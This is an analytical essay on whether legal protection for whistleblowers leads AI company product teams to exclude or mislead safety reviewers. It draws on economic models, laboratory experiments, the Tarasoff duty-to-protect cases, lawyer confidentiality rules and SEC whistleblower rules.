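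If the reward for whistleblowing is moderate, the manager tells the employee about the defect, and she usually fixes it and occasionally reports it. If the reward is very large, she would rather report the defect than fix it. The manager expects this and keeps quiet, so the defect remains and the employee has nothing to report. Beyond a certain point, larger rewards lead to less whistleblowing. Very small rewards also fail because they give employees too little reason to come forward.

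Nan and Zheng produce this exclusion effect with rewards. The AI laws and bills discussed above offer an employee remedies if her employer punishes her, but pay her nothing for reporting. Protection can at most eliminate what she personally loses by reporting, whereas a reward can grow without limit. In the model, the effect starts when rewards are very large, so protection alone may never cause it. It still could if employees already had strong moral reasons to report and only the fear of dismissal held them back, which may well be true of some safety staff.

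The model also fits a product team that notices a problem and wonders whether to mention it better than it fits dangerous-capability testing. In that testing, the evaluators usually find the problem themselves, and the product team cannot withhold a result it has not seen.

Zheng points to Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, restricted information about its faulty devices so tightly that employees struggled to see how bad the problem was. The case shows how secrecy can make harm worse. But it only weakly supports the model, because Holmes had a failing product to hide and would have had reason to be secretive even without whistleblower rewards.

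The possibility of whistleblowing can also lead a manager to choose a less accurate warning system. In Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design*, a manager decides in advance how accurate an early-warning system for defects will be. An employee who sees a warning can look for the defect and fix it, or she can blow the whistle. If whistleblowing were impossible, a manager who wanted to maximise the firm's value would choose a perfectly accurate system. When whistleblowing is possible and the reward for it is large enough, he biases the system towards pessimism if a defect initially seemed unlikely, and towards optimism if one seemed likely.

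The optimistic bias is the more worrying result for AI safety. A company that already suspected its model was dangerous would choose tests that favour reassuring results. Calendars and access records would not reveal this, because safety staff could still attend every meeting and read every document.

Nan also distinguishes reports that turn out to be well founded from those without merit. Well-founded reports increase the firm's value and encourage the employee to work harder at finding defects, while meritless ones make the firm abandon sound projects and discourage that effort. Rules that protect only reports with a reasonable basis, as California's do for reports to the attorney general, should therefore do less damage than rules that protect any disclosure.

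### A manager who shades the truth

Excluding the reviewer outright is conspicuous, so a product lead may prefer to invite her and give her a flattering account. Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, model a manager who always talks to his employee but can exaggerate, which has some downside for him.

He starts with $1 of the company's cash, invests a part of it, x, in a project and diverts the rest for his own benefit. He then learns how well the project is doing, written ω, which on average equals x. He sends the employee a message about it, t, and she chooses an action, a, that should match ω as closely as possible. She can also leak a blurred version of his message to investors, and she earns more for a clearer leak. The company is finally worth

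V = ω − β(a − ω)²,

where β measures how much it matters that the employee acts on accurate information.

The manager's pay depends on the share price. If the price rises by b for every unit in the leaked message, he gains by exaggerating until the cost of going further outweighs the benefit. With the cost that Banerjee and colleagues assume, his message is

t = ω + bε/τ,

where ε/τ is larger for a manager who finds it cheap to exaggerate. A bigger reward for leaking makes the leak clearer, so investors give it more weight, b rises and he exaggerates more.

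The employee could correct for this if she knew how much he exaggerated, but she doesn't know his ε. She could subtract 10 points if every manager overstated by 10, but if some overstate by 5 and others by 15, subtracting 10 leaves her estimate off by 5.

Leaks also help the company in this model by tying the share price more closely to the project's actual progress, which gives the manager a reason to invest more and divert less. If β is small, this benefit outweighs the harm from the employee's mistakes, and stronger incentives to leak make the company more valuable. If β is large enough, very strong incentives reduce the company's value because the harm exceeds the benefit.

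A launch review looks like a case of large β, since a reviewer who misunderstands a feature will test for the wrong dangers. But V is the company's value, and a regulator worried about public safety might accept a lower V in exchange for less misconduct. The model does not determine whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

Banerjee and colleagues find that better mandatory public disclosure leads the manager to invest more, as stronger incentives to leak would, but to distort his messages less. This is because investors pay less attention to leaks when they can learn the truth from an official report. In an extension of the model, the manager can distort the public report too. Stronger incentives to leak then make that report more informative, because investors rely on it less and he gains less by inflating it.

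For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to publish its test results in some detail. If the public already knew what a model could do, a reviewer who told a journalist would reveal little, and product staff would have less reason to mislead her. The transparency laws in California and New York move in this direction, though many things discussed in a launch meeting, such as plans for the next product, would still be secret.

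### Employees who already know

Several well-known models assume that the employee has the information from the start, so exclusion cannot happen in them. They show other ways protection could help or harm safety work.

*Whistleblowing* (2008), by Ting, a political scientist at Columbia University, models a government agency. An employee's effort determines whether a project is good, and her manager decides whether to approve it and whether to discipline her. The employee and an outside politician want only good projects to go ahead. She can blow the whistle by telling the politician how good the project is, and the politician may then overrule the manager. Protecting whistleblowers gets information to the politician, but it can also make it harder for the manager to get the employee to work hard.

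The effect of whistleblower protection depends on the manager's leanings. If he is inclined to reject projects, protection always benefits the politician because it stops the manager from suppressing the employee's effort. If he is inclined to approve them, the loss of effort can outweigh the value of the extra information, and banning whistleblowing may even be the best policy.

Managers at AI companies under commercial pressure presumably lean towards approval, which is the bad case in Ting's model. But the employee in the model makes what she reports on, and the loss of effort is easier to imagine in an engineer who builds a feature than in an evaluator who only examines it. The model's politician can also overrule the manager, whereas California's attorney general can sue over a breach of the state's AI transparency act but has no general power to approve launches. Ting's result is therefore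 a weak argument against protecting safety staff.

*Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2012) examines what happens when a company pays for silence. A top manager wants to overstate the firm's earnings. A division head may have evidence of this, and she is more likely to have it when her own division has done badly, because she knows the true figures are low. The top manager may pay her to keep quiet, so she receives extra money when her division has done badly.

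Suppose an employee earns $100,000 more if her division succeeds than if it fails. If failure also brings a 50% chance of $40,000 in hush money, the expected difference shrinks to $80,000. The possibility of whistleblowing then does harm by giving her less reason to work hard, even though nobody blows the whistle.

The company can also buy silence in advance. *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2004), a working paper that preceded the article, shows that top managers can give subordinates short-term incentives, such as stock options, so that everyone profits from a high share price. It quotes a memo that Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, wrote to the energy company's chairman before its collapse, asking whether those "who didn't get rich over the last few years" could afford to stay.

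Staff at AI companies often hold valuable equity, and OpenAI's old exit agreements made departing employees choose between keeping their equity and being free to criticise the company. Such equity makes disclosure less likely even when the law forbids retaliation. This may reassure a product lead who shares information with safety staff, but equity also gives those staff a financial interest in the launches they review.

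Friebel and Guriev nevertheless expect whistleblower protection to reduce fraud. They discuss the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened American accounting rules in 2002 after Enron and similar scandals. They argue that the act makes it easier for insiders to blow the whistle and leads auditors to look more carefully. Top managers would then have to share the gains from fraud with more people, so they would attempt it less often.

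*Whistleblowers and Product Safety* (Shy, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about dangerous products. In the model, only workers can see that a manufacturer has cut costs in a way that makes defects more likely. The possibility that a worker will speak up gives the manufacturer a reason not to make such cuts, provided that the regulator responds by making it produce the goods again. The reason is stronger if the manufacturer must also compensate injured buyers.

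Deterrence also changes the consultation example. If protection leads a company to take fewer reckless risks, its product leads have fewer embarrassing facts to hide, and the average disclosure costs less than $100 million. But deterrence doesn't lower the cost of disclosing secrets that are valuable and innocent, such as a model's design.

### Hiding who made a report

All of this assumes that protection works, but an employer can often punish people in ways that are hard to prove. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) examine how an authority should use reports when retaliation remains possible in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. In their model, an employee sends the authority a message about her boss, who threatens to punish her if the authority intervenes.

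If the authority intervenes after every report and never otherwise, any intervention reveals that the employee reported. The boss can threaten to retaliate, and never has to carry out the threat as long as it keeps her silent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority that responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them, so it has to make its actions a less reliable sign of whether someone reported.

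Suppose a regulator inspects 60% of the companies that an employee has complained about and a random 10% of the others. A complaint then raises the chance of an inspection by 50 percentage points, instead of the 100 points it would if the regulator inspected every company with a complaint and no others. A boss who punishes his staff after every inspection will sometimes punish people who said nothing, which makes the threat harder to sustain.

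Random inspections might also reduce exclusion. A product lead who could face an inspection whatever his colleagues say has a higher s in the consultation example, so leaving the reviewer out reduces his risk by less. However, the regulator would sometimes investigate a blameless company and sometimes fail to investigate a genuine complaint, and that failure would be hard to defend if the complaint concerned a biological weapon.

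### When theory predicts exclusion

In these models, protection leads to exclusion when a manager controls what the employee learns and protection raises the added harm to the manager from informing her above the value of her help. That harm depends heavily on how selectively employees disclose. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2014) found a related pattern in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, which models a whistleblower who alerts a higher court when a lower court disobeys it. In their model, whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare, and past a certain point more of it makes lower courts comply less. Even a whistleblower who wants exactly what the higher court wants blows the whistle too often.

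Reputation could provide some of the necessary restraint, but the consultation example omits it because it covers only one launch. In practice, product leads and reviewers work together repeatedly. If one disclosure would keep a reviewer from being invited to the next ten launches, and she would have prevented $5 million in losses at each, she would lose the chance to prevent $50 million in losses. A reviewer who cares about safety would be unlikely to give that up over a minor problem, and a lead who knows this can trust her. Barnes's wish to keep the labs' trust is a similar concern.

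Anonymity weakens this restraint. If the lead cannot tell who talked, he may stop inviting anyone on the safety team, so the person who talked bears only part of the loss. An anonymous channel that protects a reviewer from her boss can therefore lead to her colleagues being excluded because of her disclosure.

The example also assumes that the lead can choose whether to consult the reviewer, but he often can't, because procedures such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework make a review compulsory. He still chooses how early and how frankly to talk to the reviewer. Banerjee and colleagues' model, in which a manager exaggerates, is a better guide to those choices than an example in which the lead leaves the reviewer out.

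## Laboratory experiments on reporting and exclusion

The models in the previous section assume that people share less with a colleague who may disclose what she learns. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption because the experimenter sees every lie, report and refusal to work with someone. In the lab, even people who have done nothing wrong often avoid colleagues who have already reported someone. Achiam predicted that people would avoid colleagues merely because a rule protects them, but there is much less evidence for this.

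### Groups that choose their own members

*Nobody likes a rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2012) reports the experiment closest to a decision about invitations. The experimenters divided 192 students into groups of three and let some of the groups choose their members. In each of nine rounds, a player drew a random number of points up to 300 and received however many she claimed to have drawn. The other members of her group saw both numbers and could report a lie to a central authority, which then fined every liar in the group three times her own exaggeration. A player who drew 100 and claimed 250 earned 250 points if nobody reported her, but lost 200 if somebody did. Reporters received no reward, and the lies cost the other players nothing.

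After the third and sixth rounds, the computer removed one random member from each group of three. For half of the students, the computer also assigned the removed players to new groups at random. For the other half, the remaining members of each group voted on each candidate. Voters knew only the candidate's average claim, whether she had reported anyone and whether she had paid a fine. A single veto kept her out of that group, and if every group rejected her, she earned nothing for the next three rounds.

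Voters used their veto 70% of the time when a candidate had reported someone, and 48% of the time when the candidate had not. If two voters decide independently, a candidate who has reported someone avoids a veto from both about 9% of the time, and any other candidate about 27% of the time.

Voters who had told no lies in the previous three rounds also shunned reporters. A record of reporting roughly doubled the odds that they would veto a candidate, after Reuben and Stephenson controlled for the other information voters saw. The voters knew nothing else about the candidates, so differences in ability or personality are unlikely to explain the result. Candidates with suspiciously high claims, who had probably lied, did much better and were vetoed only 30% of the time.

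Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest players may expect to be tempted to act dishonestly one day, or may find reporters self-righteous. If either explanation is right, a product lead with nothing to hide might still prefer to exclude a known whistleblower from discussions.

Voting also reduced reporting. Players who saw a lie reported it 32% of the time when the computer assigned groups, but only 17% of the time when groups voted. Honest players were about as willing to report in both versions, but they saw fewer lies when groups voted because the liars ended up together. The drop therefore looks more like an exclusion effect than a chilling effect. In about a fifth of the groups that chose their members, everyone lied in every round after the third, which happened in none of the randomly assigned groups.

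Players who knew that votes were coming also lied more in the first three rounds, 52% of the time compared with 34% in the random version. If the same happened at a company, letting a product team choose its reviewers could make the team more careless even before it excluded any of them.

The game leaves out most of the reasons for inviting a safety reviewer. Adding a third member raised the maximum each player could receive from 225 points to 300, but she had no advice to offer, and her reports protected nobody because the lies had no victims. A real reviewer can give advice and protect people, which should make a product team less hostile than these students were. But a team at an AI company has far more to lose from a disclosure than the students, who earned an average of $22.84, including $15 for turning up.

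People with nothing at stake judge those who report wrongdoing more favorably. In studies described by Kellogg Insight (2024), participants considered employees who turned in coworkers for offences such as stealing more moral and more hirable. They considered employees who kept quiet more loyal but less moral. In another experiment, accounting professionals became less willing to recommend a strong job candidate when they learned that she had once blown the whistle, but they had the least favorable view of a candidate who had discovered wrongdoing and said nothing.

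A safety reviewer's reputation could therefore suffer from silence as well as from disclosure. But nearly everyone agrees that stealing is wrong, whereas colleagues may honestly disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. Someone who goes public over such a disagreement probably can't expect the same approval.

### Protection brought more reports but less attention to them

Participants in Reuben and Stephenson's game had no legal protection. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, varied protection in an experiment at the University of Hamburg. Their main comparison involved 240 students, half of whom played with protection and half without.

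In each of 30 rounds, a student playing an employer could gain 50 points by breaking a rule, which made a passive third party lose up to 70. The employee saw what the employer did and could report it, truthfully or not, to a prosecutor, who saw only whether there was a report. The prosecutor gained points for investigating a guilty employer and lost points for investigating an innocent one. Finally, the employer could fire the employee, who then earned nothing instead of a wage of 40. In the version with protection, the employer could not fire an employee who had made a report, even a false one.

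Employees had good reason to want this protection. Some were more productive than any replacement, so an employer who fired one lost 10 points. Without protection, employers still fired 30% of these employees who reported, but only 1% of those who kept quiet.

Mechtenberg and her colleagues had predicted that protection would lead to more reports, more detection and less misconduct. Only the first of these happened.

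| Outcome | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees report real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees report real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees report an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees report an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Prosecutor investigates after a report | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that goes undetected | 29% | 38% |
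| Employers with less productive employees break the rule | 38% | 39% |
| Employers with more productive employees break the rule | 42% | 56% |

Protection greatly increased reports of real misconduct, but it also greatly increased unfounded reports, especially from less productive employees whom the employer would otherwise have fired. Prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports, and more misconduct escaped detection. Employers with productive employees broke the rules more often, but this increase may have been due to chance.

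In an earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), the same economists said that fraudulent claims weakened investigation. Their later analysis suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In one version of the experiment, an employee gained protection only if an investigation confirmed her report. Unfounded reports became rare, and 76% of reports were true, compared with 71% without protection. Prosecutors nevertheless investigated only 79% of reports, compared with 93% without protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative a protected person's report is.

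A safety reviewer's colleagues could therefore take her warnings less seriously because the law protects her, even if she attends every launch meeting.

The effect is probably smaller at an AI company than in the experiment. Evaluators usually have test results that others can check, whereas the prosecutor in the experiment had only the report. Evaluators may also have other job offers and little reason to invent a danger to keep their jobs. When Mechtenberg and her colleagues removed the employer's financial reason to fire weak employees, unfounded reports almost disappeared without protection, but protected employees still reported innocent employers about half the time, perhaps because the game had no penalty for doing so. California's reasonable-cause requirement should discourage unfounded reports.

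Protection also deterred misconduct more effectively in that variation. Employers with less productive employees broke the rule 32% of the time with protection and 50% without it, so the lack of deterrence in the main comparison was not a general result.

In these games, the employee always saw what the employer had done. The experiment therefore provides good evidence on how protection affects speaking up, but it cannot test whether employers would respond to protection by withholding information from employees.

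### Managers who can withhold cooperation

Another Hamburg experiment, with 147 students, tested something closer to Achiam's prediction by letting managers withhold cooperation. A manager first decided whether to embezzle money from a third party, and an employee could report her. The manager could then send the employee points, which were tripled, in the hope that he would return a good share. She could also send nothing or take points from him.

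Some employees could report without the manager finding out until the end of the round. Others were guaranteed that she could not take points from them if they reported, and some had both protections. Managers sent points 30% of the time with no protection, 34% with anonymity alone and 26% with the guarantee alone. These differences could be due to chance. With both protections, managers sent points only 17% of the time, clearly less often than with anonymity alone. Embezzlement also fell, from 32% with anonymity alone to 8% with both.

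This is weak evidence that strong protection can make managers less cooperative. Only 19 students played managers in the versions with anonymity, and the rounds with the guarantee always came after those without it. Managers who had already lost points to ungrateful employees may have grown less trusting even without the guarantee.

Cooperation may also have fallen mainly because employees had fewer chances to show loyalty, rather than because managers feared being reported. Managers tended to cooperate more after an employee did not report embezzlement, perhaps because they took the silence as a sign of loyalty. When protection deterred embezzlement, employees had less to stay silent about. Trust that depends on covering up misconduct does little for a safety team, so a company could lose some of it without making its launches more dangerous.

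Anonymity can also spread suspicion. In a separate experiment, participants who did not know which co-worker had blown the whistle acted as if all of them had and cooperated less with everyone. This supports the earlier worry that one anonymous disclosure could lead others to stop inviting the whole safety team.

### Colleagues who challenge a plan

A safety reviewer may annoy a product team by objecting to its plans, without reporting anyone. Management researchers distinguish "challenging voice", which questions current practice, from "supportive voice", which defends it. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) used one field study and two experiments to compare how managers respond to each.

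The field study covered 281 restaurants. Managers gave lower performance ratings to employees who challenged existing practice than to those who supported it, according to a summary in the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*. Field data alone cannot rule out that the challengers were worse at their jobs, or that managers remembered an employee as difficult because they already disliked her work.

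In one experiment, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read about an employee who either challenged or supported a practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer than the supporter, and were less willing to adopt her ideas. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a chain of bookshops. Members who raised challenges also tended to get lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

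These experiments were small, and a third may have been left out of the published article. In 2009, UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* described a working paper by Burris with three experiments, but the published article has two. If the missing experiment gave weaker results, the article overstates the effect. This is less worrying because later studies by other researchers found much the same pattern.

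Iowa State University's *How you speak up at work can affect whether you're picked* (2021) describes a study of a class of business students who worked in assigned teams for several months, rated each other, and then chose their own teams. Students who often challenged others had a reputation for high-quality work, but their classmates preferred supportive teammates. The study was not a controlled experiment, so other traits of the supportive students may explain some of their popularity. Still, it suggests that people can respect a critic's work and not choose to work with her.

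A more recent pair of studies found an exception that matters for safety staff. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes surveys of 143 managers and 266 of their employees in China, and an experiment in which 528 American adults imagined leading an employee. In both studies, leaders gave less power to employees who challenged them, because they saw those employees as a threat to their leadership. Leaders did not feel threatened if the employee also gave them a lot of practical help, for example with a heavy workload.

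A reviewer who helps a product team fix problems may therefore be able to object often and still hear about the next launch. This fits Askell's experience at Anthropic and suggests that companies should give safety staff enough time to help with solutions, because a team has less reason to want a reviewer who only raises objections.

Employees with close relationships to their supervisors were less likely to raise concerns about risks, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships*. A friendly team that includes its safety reviewer in everything could therefore hear fewer warnings from her.

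The restaurant employees and students in these studies also chose to challenge others, whereas a safety reviewer does so because it is her job. Colleagues may therefore take her objections less personally, or they may come to expect trouble whenever she appears. Either way, weakening whistleblower protection would not make them resent her objections less.

An experiment closer to the AI dispute would vary only the reviewer's right to disclose. Students playing product leads would decide how much to tell a reviewer whose advice could raise the leads' earnings. Only some reviewers could pass information to an outsider without penalty, and none would have disclosed anything before. If leads told the protected reviewers less from the first round, that would be an exclusion effect. Keeping the same pairs together for many rounds would show whether leads became more open with reviewers who seldom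 used the right.

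## Evidence from therapists, lawyers and corporate compliance staff

Therapists, lawyers and compliance officers can do their jobs only if people tell them embarrassing or dangerous things. All three groups have faced rules, or proposed rules, that made it more likely that what they heard would be disclosed. Each time, critics predicted, as Achiam did, that people would stop confiding in these professionals. Unlike the laboratory games, these cases involve real working relationships.

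The best evidence concerns therapists. Many noticed patients becoming more guarded after courts required therapists to act when patients made threats, but psychotherapy did not collapse, though some critics had expected it to.

### Therapists' duty to protect strangers

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff, a student who had rejected him. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar for psychiatric evaluation. Officers questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October. Her parents sued the university and its therapists.

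California's supreme court ruled in 1974 that therapists had a duty to warn a patient's intended victim. It reheard the case after professional associations protested, and in 1976 it replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim, for example by warning them or calling the police. The duty applies when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else. Most other states adopted some form of the duty. Soulier, Maislen and Beck (2010), in *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, counted statutes in all but 13 states, some requiring therapists to warn and others only permitting it.

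*Warning Third Parties* (Rosenhan, Teitelbaum and colleagues, 1993) sets out the critics' argument against requiring therapists to warn third parties. Without a promise of confidentiality, troubled people might never seek help, patients might hide their violent thoughts, and therapists might turn dangerous people away. Critics argued that the duty could therefore cause more violence than it prevented, and one predicted the "end of effective psychotherapy".

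Poddar's history may be an example. According to the California Supreme Court, he stopped seeing his psychologist as soon as the police released him. Buckner and Firestone (2000), in *Where the Public Peril Begins*, point out that, according to the records of his criminal case, his therapy ended later, in October.

### What therapists noticed

In 1984, Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch published a national survey on the ruling's effects. *Psychotherapists' Duty to Warn* (Small, 1985) reports that they approached 2,875 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers in eight large metropolitan areas, and that 59.5% replied. The survey let them compare therapists in California with those elsewhere, and attitudes in 1975 with attitudes in 1980.

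Therapists everywhere became more willing to protect potential victims, most of all in California. Therapists there were also more likely to have issued warnings. This is good evidence that the duty made therapists speak up. It may understate the effect, because the case also changed practice in other states and the court had issued its first ruling by 1975. But the researchers asked therapists, who could not report what their patients had kept from them.

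Rosenhan and colleagues addressed candor more directly in 1987, when they surveyed psychiatrists and psychologists in California. A little under half replied, 872 in all. About 60% of those who answered the question said patients seemed at least somewhat reluctant to share certain information once they knew the therapist might discuss their case with a third party. Most of these therapists chose "somewhat", and only 13% gave an unqualified yes. About 72% did not think any patient had ever left therapy because of a possible breach of confidence.

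The survey also found a kind of avoidance that Achiam did not mention. About 46% of the therapists said they avoided potentially dangerous patients. Of those who gave reasons, 40% cited fear of liability under the ruling, which amounts to nearly one in five of the therapists surveyed. More cited the nature of the work, including its difficulty, and some feared for their own safety. Many would therefore have avoided these patients without the ruling.

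Therapists who disliked the ruling had a reason to exaggerate its harm, and half of the therapists sent the survey never replied. Rosenhan and colleagues also had no comparison group outside California. They suggest that patients are more likely to leave the more reason they have to expect disclosure. Part of their evidence is that half of the therapists who felt they had lost patients brought up disclosure when a patient threatened harm. But about half of all the therapists who replied brought it up then, so the figures do not show that the timing mattered.

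The therapists also reported some benefits. About 41% had become more inclined to consult other professionals about dangerous patients, and 37% discussed the risk of violence more often. A rule that discourages patients from talking openly may therefore lead therapists to ask more questions. A safety reviewer with stronger protection might likewise ask a product team more questions, which could make up for some of the information the team no longer volunteers.

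The relationship between therapist and patient often survived an actual warning. *Application of the Tarasoff ruling and its effect on the victim* describes interviews with 46 trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco, 22 of whom had issued a warning. They reported that in most cases the warning had little effect on their relationship with the patient or improved it. But they issued most of these warnings in hospital wards and emergency rooms, where a patient may find it hard to leave.

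Such warnings were also uncommon. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* counts 229 in San Francisco from 1987 to 1989, or about 76 a year. Most patients therefore never saw their therapist break a confidence. Many did not hear that it could happen, since only 22% of the therapists in the 1987 survey always discussed it with their patients.

### Homicides in states with a duty to warn

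Surveys of therapists cannot establish whether the duty to warn saved lives on balance. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) examined homicides and concluded that a mandatory duty raised a state's homicide rate by about 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people.

States adopted their laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that adopted a duty with states that had none. Suppose the homicide rate in a state without a duty falls 10%, from 8 to 7.2 per 100,000. Over the same years, another state adopts a duty and its rate falls from 10 to 9.45. If its rate had also fallen 10%, it would have reached 9. The actual rate is 5% higher than that, and researchers using this method would attribute the difference to the duty.

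An earlier version of the analysis appears in a dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011). It applies this reasoning to data from 1981 to 2003, using an equation that in simplified form is

ln h = αM + βD + γX + s + y.

Here h is a state's homicide rate in a given year. M is 1 if the state required therapists to act on a serious threat and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if it only allowed them to. X covers measured influences such as unemployment and police spending, s accounts for lasting differences between states, and y accounts for nationwide changes that year. Edwards also allowed each state its own trend. The estimate of α was about 0.05, or roughly 5% more homicides.

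This method fails if something else that affects homicides changed in the same states around the same time. Crack cocaine is an obvious candidate because its spread contributed to killings in American cities in the 1980s, when many states adopted the duty. Edwards had no consistent measure of crack use, so the study used drug-related deaths for some years and federal cocaine arrests for others.

Several checks make a general crime wave a less likely explanation. Robbery, larceny and car theft showed almost no relationship with the duty. Homicides did not rise in the years just before a state adopted it. Duties created by courts had about the same effect as those passed by legislatures, although judges are less likely than legislators to have been responding to crime. The effect was larger among killings by people who knew their victims, the kind that a therapist's warning might have prevented.

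Even so, the size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites an estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, homicides by this group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. The rise could be smaller if the duty also kept many dangerous people out of treatment, since they would not count as recent patients.

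The comparison has another weakness, because California and a few other states adopted the duty before the data begin. If its effect grew over time, as Edwards's estimates weakly suggest, homicide trends in these states already included some of the harm, so they are a poor baseline. Edwards also had no data on therapy itself, so the study cannot show whether patients said less, stayed away or could not find a therapist willing to treat them.

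The eleven jurisdictions that permitted warnings without requiring them are a closer comparison to the AI dispute. Texas, for example, lets a therapist disclose a threat but does not require it. Edwards found no significant effect of such laws on homicides. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out either harm or benefit, so they are only weak evidence that permitting warnings does less harm than requiring them.

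Therapists' behavior before the ruling supports the same conclusion. Rosenhan and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which half of the therapists who treated potentially dangerous patients had warned a potential victim, a victim's family or the police at least once before 1976. Professional ethics allowed these warnings, so the ruling mostly turned a permission into a duty. Studies of its effects therefore provide little evidence about what happened when therapists first gained the permission.

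### Lawyers and their clients

American lawyers have traditionally promised even more secrecy than therapists. Fischel (1998), in *Lawyers and Confidentiality*, describes a lawyer whose client reveals information that could save another person from a wrongful murder conviction and a death sentence. Under the rules as the profession then understood them, the lawyer had to stay silent, even if speaking would not implicate the client.

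Achiam's argument has the same structure as the American Bar Association's case for secrecy between lawyers and clients. In a comment on its model rules, which the law firm McGuireWoods quotes, the association argues that secrecy builds trust and so encourages clients to speak "fully and frankly", even about legally damaging matters. The lawyer can then advise them against doing wrong.

Fred Zacharias, a law professor at Cornell, tested the bar's assumption in a study published in 1989. *Fred Zacharias's Skeptical Moralism* recounts that he asked lawyers and clients in Tompkins County, New York, what lawyers told clients about confidentiality and its exceptions, and whether the exceptions led clients to withhold information.

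Many clients had never heard about the confidentiality rule that was meant to make them candid. About 23% of the lawyers "almost never" told clients about it, and 60% told them in fewer than half of their cases. 73% of clients said their first lawyer had not mentioned confidentiality, and 42% wrongly believed it had no exceptions. The survey also suggested that lawyers underestimate how much clients would still share if they understood the exceptions.

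This is weak evidence about what clients would do. The sample was small and came from one fairly uniform county. A client who says she would still confide in her lawyer may also behave differently when she has something to hide. The answers about what lawyers had told their clients are more reliable. They suggest that a narrow new exception would change little at first, because few clients would notice it. Clients who believe that secrecy is absolute might react more strongly after a well-publicised disclosure.

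The same could happen at an AI company. California requires developers to tell covered safety staff about their rights, but not to tell product managers. A product manager may know nothing about the law until a colleague uses it, or may wrongly think it protects leaks to the press. Even therapists were often confused about their own duty. Of those who answered Rosenhan and colleagues' question, 29% thought the ruling applied to every threat, however unlikely the patient was to carry it out.

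### The fight over noisy withdrawal

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to set standards for companies' lawyers. In November 2002, the SEC proposed that a lawyer who found evidence of a serious violation should first report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive and, if they did not respond properly, to the board or one of its committees.

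If the board also failed to act and the violation threatened substantial harm, an outside lawyer would have to make a "noisy withdrawal". She would resign, tell the SEC that she had done so for professional reasons, and disown any filing she believed to be misleading. She would not have to reveal what she had learned, but the SEC would know which company and which disowned filings to examine.

Lawyers' groups objected that executives would stop confiding in lawyers who might have to alert the SEC. In January 2003 the SEC adopted the duty to report inside the company and postponed the noisy withdrawal requirement. It also asked for comments on an alternative under which the company would disclose that its lawyer had resigned, but it never adopted either proposal. The final rule permits but does not require lawyers to reveal confidential information to the SEC to prevent serious violations.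 *Place-Based Versus Practice-Based Norms for American Lawyers* notes that these rules cover only lawyers who represent publicly traded companies.

The noisy withdrawal rule never took effect, so nobody could observe whether it would silence executives. The lawyers' success in opposing it shows that they could persuade a regulator, but they had other reasons to resist the rule, such as the risk of losing clients or facing lawsuits.

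The duty to report inside the company might also make managers somewhat less candid, because a manager who confides in the company's lawyer now risks a report to the board. The SEC accepted that risk, presumably because a lawyer works for the company and the board is entitled to know what its managers are doing. A safety reviewer who takes a concern to the board can make the same argument to an angry product lead.

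### Rewards for reporting to the securities regulator

Compliance officers and internal auditors are the most similar of these groups to safety staff. They work inside the company, look for problems that others may prefer to leave alone, and need colleagues to show them documents and answer questions. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered people who reported securities violations to the SEC 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceeded $1 million.

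Companies predicted that employees would bypass hotlines and compliance departments to get this money. Workforce Bulletin, a blog on employment law, warned that the new incentives might defeat the purpose of compliance programs by "driving whistleblowers outside the organization". Large companies lobbied the SEC to make employees report internally first, but it refused in 2011 by three votes to two (Hudson, *In Setback for Corporate Lobbyists, Whistleblowers Can Take Tips First*).

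The SEC tried to encourage internal reporting. If an employee reports inside the company and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as if she had come to it on the day she reported internally. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, she can receive credit for those too. Taking part in the company's internal procedures can also increase her award.

Compliance and audit staff face stricter limits. They generally cannot claim an award for what they learn in their work, with three exceptions:

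- They reasonably believe that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- They reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since they told the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their supervisor, or since they learned of the problem in circumstances suggesting that these people already knew.

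These limits apply to payment and do not forbid reporting. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties. The employee had reported a problem internally, then went to the SEC after the company took no action for 120 days.

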